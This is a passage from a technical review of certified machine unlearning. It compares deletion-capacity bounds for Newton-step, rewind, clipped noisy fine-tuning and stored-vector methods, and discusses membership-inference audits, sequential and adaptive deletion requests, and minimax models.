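| Differential privacy, from Huang and Canonne | No | 1/n + dm²/(ε²n²) | 1,000 |
| Newton step, analysis by Sekhari and colleagues | No | m/n + √d m²/(εn²) | 6,200 |
| Newton step, analysis by Regehr and colleagues | No | 1/n + (m/n)² + dm⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 31,000 |
| Continued descent, from Allouah and colleagues | Yes | 1/n + (m/n)² | 100,000 |
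| Retraining from scratch | Yes | 1/n + (m/n)² | 100,000 |

The better analysis raises the deletion capacity of the 2021 algorithm about fivefold here, but the capacity still falls in proportion to 1/d^(1/4) as the number of model parameters, d, grows. It is an open problem whether an algorithm with limited storage could match retraining.

### An objection to the accuracy requirement

Regehr and colleagues also criticise how the 2021 paper and later work measure accuracy. Deletion capacity depends only on models that the company publishes after a request. It sets no accuracy requirement for the comparison model, which comes from a smaller dataset that never contained the deleted points.

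An algorithm can exploit this omission by checking the size of the dataset. If the dataset is smaller than n and there is no request, the algorithm publishes a random model from a region around the minimum wide enough to contain every model the full dataset could have produced. After a real request, it can therefore publish a model close to the old one, which was trained on the deleted data, with a probability limited only by ε. Regehr and colleagues prove that an algorithm of this kind is optimal under the older definition, but say that it goes against the spirit of unlearning. They would require the comparison model to be accurate as well.

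The 2021 algorithm does not use this trick, since it adds the same noise in both cases. The change of definition also hardly affects the best achievable accuracy. Under the older definition, the exponential factor is e^(−2ε/d) instead of e^(−2ε/(d+2)). Both are very close to 1 when the model has thousands of parameters and ε is at most 1.

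## Non-convex models and repeated deletion requests

The 2021 algorithm handles a single deletion request for a model with a convex loss. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and people request deletion at different times. Sekhari and colleagues left non-convex losses and repeated requests open, and their proof does not extend to either.

### Why the proof needs a single minimum

The 2021 proof relies on strong convexity to limit how far a deletion can move the minimum. Non-convex losses have no such limit. Suppose each point's loss has two valleys, at −1 and +1, one slightly deeper than the other. If the +1 valley is deeper for 51 points and the −1 valley is deeper for 50, the average loss is lowest near +1. Deleting two of the 51 makes the average loss lowest near −1, so the minimum jumps by about 2. It would jump just as far with 500,001 points against 500,000. A Newton step uses only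 the slope and curvature where it starts, so it stays in the valley near +1.

The step moves towards a point where the slope is zero. Where the loss curves downwards, that point is a maximum, so the step can even go in the wrong direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse and the step is undefined. The proof also assumes that training ended exactly at the minimum, which is impractical for modern deep networks, as Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*.

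### Rewinding the training run

Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete does not use the Hessian. The company saves a copy of the model partway through training. When a deletion request arrives, it goes back to that copy rather than to the start, which would be full retraining. It then continues training on only the remaining data and adds Gaussian noise to the result.

The noise has to hide any effect the deleted points had on the model before the copy was saved. Gradient steps of a suitable size never push two models further apart on a convex loss, but on a non-convex loss each step can multiply the distance between them by 1 plus the step size times the maximum curvature. If that factor is 1.1, the distance can grow 45-fold in 40 steps and almost 14,000-fold in 100. The method therefore needs a limit on curvature, and Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Unlearning for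 Neural Networks* that its noise grows exponentially with that limit.

The guarantee also requires every training step to use the whole dataset. When Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) ran the method for *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, they limited training to 40 passes through the data because more passes would have required far more noise. The original model reached only about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%.

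### Clipped, noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues make no assumptions about the loss or how the company trained the original model. They first shrink the trained parameters, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀. They then take T gradient steps of size γ on the remaining data, capping the length of each gradient at C₁ and adding Gaussian noise to every parameter after each step.

The proof compares this run with one that starts from a model retrained without the deleted points. The two runs start at most 2C₀ apart, and each step can push them apart by at most another 2γC₁, whatever the shape of the loss. The noise hides the gap if its variance is

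σ² = 9 log(1/δ)/(ε²T) × (C₀ + C₁γT)².

With more steps, more rounds of noise help hide the initial gap, but each step can also widen it. The noise is lowest at T = C₀/(γC₁), or 200 steps if C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01. A second version caps the length of the parameter vector, rather than the gradient, after each step. It needs fewer steps but may need more noise in each. After the noisy steps, the company can train normally on the remaining data without weakening the guarantee.

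They tested both versions at ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000 by deleting a random 10% of CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, from a network with 20,000 parameters. Both versions reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining. To reach 50%, they needed 23 and 24 passes, compared with 30 for retraining. On CIFAR-100, using features from a network trained on public images, the advantage shrank to 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

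In one plotted run, accuracy fell to almost zero during 30 noisy steps and then overtook retraining within about one pass. They conclude that some of the original training survives, but the settings make this doubtful. Each step halves the parameters before adding noise, so 30 steps shrink the original model's direct contribution by a factor of about a billion. The capped gradients can contribute a length of at most 0.2, while the accumulated noise has a length of about 40. The quick recovery may be due more to the random starting point than to anything left of the original model.

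Koloskova and colleagues measure test accuracy but do not derive a bound on population risk, so their method is certified but its deletion capacity is unknown. Deletion capacity depends on the most damaging request, so measuring accuracy after a random deletion cannot establish it.

### An audit of deletion methods

Sarmasarkar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on clipped fine-tuning, tested how much trace of deleted data various unlearning methods leave. They set aside 4,500 of 45,000 CIFAR-100 training images. In each run, they trained a network on a random half of these plus the other 40,500 images, then applied an unlearning method to delete that half. An auditor used the final model to guess which of the 4,500 images had been in the training set.

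The auditor could first use 50 practice runs to measure how confident the model tends to be about each image after deleting it and when it was never trained on it. If deletion leaves no trace, about half of the auditor's guesses are correct. A higher success rate gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

| Method | Certificate | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped, noisy fine-tuning | Any loss | About 0 | Not tested |
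| Newton-style update | Convex losses only | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data | None | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Raising the loss on deleted data, then fine-tuning | None | 79.5 | 0.17 |

Rewind-to-delete also had low bounds. The Newton-style update had the highest bound in the table. It is the only one of the last three methods with a certificate, but the certificate does not cover this network, which fails its convexity condition. By the paper's formula, a bound of 142.5 means the auditor got roughly 71% of 3,000 guesses right. The bound is so large because it combines evidence about all the deleted images. Ten times as much noise cut the bound to 0.20 but also cut test accuracy from 51% to 19%. The audit used fixed amounts of noise instead of deriving them from a promised ε, so it shows that the method left clear traces but does not refute a specific guarantee.

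The low bounds are much weaker evidence, because a low bound may mean that the data is gone or only that this auditor could not find it. For the certified methods, the auditor had to guess which three of six batches of 750 images had been in the training set, a choice among only 20 possibilities. The same formula implies that even an auditor who was right in all 100 runs could have reported a bound of only about 3.2. The bound for clipped fine-tuning stayed near zero even with ε set to 100,000, a value that gives practically no guarantee. On the Shakespeare text, the bound was 0.17 for a method with no guarantee.

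Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited the 2021 algorithm on a convex loss with one parameter. They chose a cubic loss because the Newton step is exact for a squared loss, and they placed the remaining points at 0 and the deleted points at −10 to maximize the step's error. The audit's lower bound was 0.29 with noise set for ε = 5 and 2.3 with noise set for ε = 100. For ε = 800 it was 10.2, the highest value they could measure with 200,000 test samples.

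Part of the gap arises because the 2021 proof uses a loose error bound. Even in this example, the step missed the retrained model by only 22% of that bound, so the algorithm added about four and a half times as much noise as it needed. For a logistic loss, the miss was 0.003% of the bound, and the audit found nothing. The 2021 algorithm may therefore be able to delete more points from ordinary models than has been proven, but a company would need a tighter proof before it could reduce the noise.

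### Requests that arrive one after another

Handling a series of deletion requests, where the training set only shrinks, is a different problem from learning on a stream of data, where new records keep arriving and the company keeps training. Several papers call their deletion methods "online" but mainly address the first problem.

The 2021 proof assumes that the model starts at an exact minimum and that the Hessian was computed there. After one deletion, the parameters are slightly off the new minimum and contain noise, and the stored Hessian was computed at the old one. If the company started the next deletion from these parameters, errors and noise would build up. It could instead return to the original model each time and apply all the requests so far in one step, but it would have to keep that model and invert a new d × d matrix for every request. Descent-to-Delete avoids this build-up,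 but it has to read the remaining data.

Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, avoid the repeated inversions by never updating the original Hessian, so the company inverts it only once. For each deleted point, the company multiplies that inverse by the point's gradient at the original model, divides by n, and adds the result to the current parameters. The order of the requests makes no difference, and each deletion needs on the order of d² operations instead of d³.

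Using the old Hessian adds an extra error. In the earlier example of deleting 8 and 10 from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the 2021 algorithm moves the average from 6 to exactly 4. With the old Hessian, the step is −12/(5 × 2) = −1.2, which gives 4.8. The step is too short because the old Hessian still includes the curvature of the deleted points. This error is proportional to (m/n)², like the Newton step's own error, so the deletion capacity is again on the order of n√ε/d^(1/4). Storage is still on the order of d².

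Suriyakumar and Wilson also cover penalties with sharp corners, such as the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. In this version, the company stores noiseless parameters and draws fresh noise for each published model. In the version for smooth penalties, each update starts from the previous noisy model and adds a little more noise. The standard deviations of these additions add up to the amount the proof requires, but independent noise partly cancels. After 100 deletions, the standard deviation of the combined noise seems to be only about 12% of the required amount. The company could fix this by using fresh, full-sized noise in both versions.

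In a test with 5,000 deletions from a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, their method was on average 2,611 times faster than retraining and 2,045 times faster than the Newton step. For a model of warfarin doses with an absolute-value penalty, it was 30 times faster than retraining. They fixed the noise level at 0.01 in these two tests instead of calculating it from a chosen ε.

They also found a problem that affects their own method, Guo and colleagues' method and the 2021 algorithm. Companies often choose a penalty's strength by cross-validation, which tests each candidate setting on data held out from training. A deleted record may have influenced that choice. In their example with n = 100, 99 points are at −0.01 and one is at 100, and the company chooses between no penalty and an infinite one. The outlier makes the infinite penalty look better, so the model is 0, and it stays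 at 0 after the outlier is deleted. Retraining would choose no penalty and give −0.01. The noise is on the order of 1/n², or 0.0001, which is far too small to hide the difference. With ordinary data, a near tie between two settings could have the same effect.

### Storing one vector per record

Qiao and colleagues do most of the work before any request arrives. For every training point, they estimate how the final parameters would have differed if training had skipped that point. They follow the difference through the training run:

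new difference ≈ (I − ηH) × old difference + (η/b) × the point's gradient.

Here η is the step size, b is the number of points in a batch, I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian for the current batch. The last term applies only when the batch contains the point. The company stores the final difference for each point as a vector of d numbers. To delete several points, it adds their vectors to the model, then adds noise.

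This method requires neither a convex loss nor a model at its minimum, and the company never has to compute a full Hessian. But the estimate is reliable only if training is stable. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 0.8 in a direction with curvature 2 and by 1.2 in a direction with curvature −2. Qiao and colleagues know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all the conditions of their error bound.

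They compared the methods by deleting 20% of the images in a handwritten-digit dataset, one at a time. The first two rows of the table omit constants.

| | Newton step of 2021 | Suriyakumar and Wilson | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored | d² | d² | nd |
| Operations for m separate deletions | md³ | md² | md |
| Total deletion time, logistic regression | 509 s | 23 s | 0.007 s |
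| Total deletion time, small neural network | 5,810 s | 191 s | 0.03 s |
| Accuracy lost compared with retraining, neural network | 10.25 points | 11 points | 2.25 points |

The Newton step took about eight times as long as retraining the neural network. Qiao and colleagues' method took milliseconds, after 534 seconds of preparation. However, the neural network results use ε = 100 and δ = 0.1, which offer almost no protection.

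The storage advantage also depends on having few records. The vectors for the neural network took 0.08 GB and the Hessian 1.78 GB, which implies a training set of only about 1,000 images. With all 60,000 images in the MNIST digit collection, the vectors would take about 5 GB. The method's storage grows with n, which the 2021 paper aimed to avoid. The vectors may also reveal information about the training data, so Qiao and colleagues suggest that users could keep their own vectors and submit them with their deletion requests.

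For strongly convex losses, they state a deletion capacity on the order of (1/ρ)ⁿ/√d, where ρ is below 1. This grows exponentially with n and soon exceeds the number of records, although they also quote the 2021 paper's upper limit, which is a fixed fraction of the records. Their risk bound treats the remaining points as a random sample, whereas deletion capacity is defined for the worst-case request. In the earlier coin-flip example, such a request led to a poor result even with exact deletion, and more flips would not help if the same share were deleted.

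The exponentially small error behind the formula is doubtful too. The proof lets the step size approach zero, but tiny steps barely reduce the difference, so ρ cannot stay at a fixed value below 1. In the paper's own logistic regression test with 30% of the data deleted, the method's distance from the retrained model was 0.210, compared with 0.247 for both older methods. The evidence supports the method's speed well, but not its claimed capacity.

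### Requests that depend on published models

A certificate normally covers any request chosen without looking at the algorithm's random choices, but a published model can reveal those choices. Guo and colleagues, for example, draw their noise once, during training. Suppose this noise pushes one weight up in half of all training runs and down in the other half. An attacker who can tell which happened requests the deletion of record A if the weight went up and record B if it went down. Every model that results from deleting A then has the weight pushed up, whereas retraining without A would push it up only half the time, so the two distributions are easy to tell apart even though the algorithm did exactly what its proof requires.

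Gupta and colleagues showed that sharded training can fail in a similar way, because the models reveal how the company divided the data. To prevent this, they use differential privacy to hide the algorithm's internal randomness from the people requesting deletions. Adding fresh noise to every published model also prevents the attack in the example, as long as the algorithm keeps no other random choices from earlier rounds.

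Suriyakumar and Wilson say that their method can handle deletion requests that depend on a published model, but they treat the request as fixed in their proof. In their "adaptive" experiment, 90% of the deleted digits were 8s and 10% were 3s, so the request was unbalanced but did not depend on a published model. Their version for smooth penalties also carries old noise forward.

Chourasia and Shah pointed out that even retraining without a deleted record can leak information about it if other people's deletion requests depended on the earlier model. Suppose that Alice's record causes a published spam filter to block a message, and Bob deletes his record only if he sees that message blocked. If Alice later asks for deletion, the company can retrain without her record, but the absence of Bob's record still reveals something about hers. They conclude that protecting deleted records also requires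 privacy for the records that remain, which brings back much of the loss of accuracy that certified unlearning was meant to avoid.

### Deletion capacity for minimax models

In minimax learning, one set of parameters is trained to lower a loss and another to raise it, as when a classifier trains against an opponent that alters its inputs. Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the stored-Hessian approach to this setting in *Certified Minimax Unlearning with Generalization Rates and Deletion Capacity*. According to Qiao and colleagues, the error is again on the order of (m/n)² and the noise raises the risk in proportion to √d, so deletion capacity scales as n/d^(1/4), as in the 2021 paper. The method still requires an explicit Hessian and convexity assumptions, so the result does not extend to adversarially trained neural networks.
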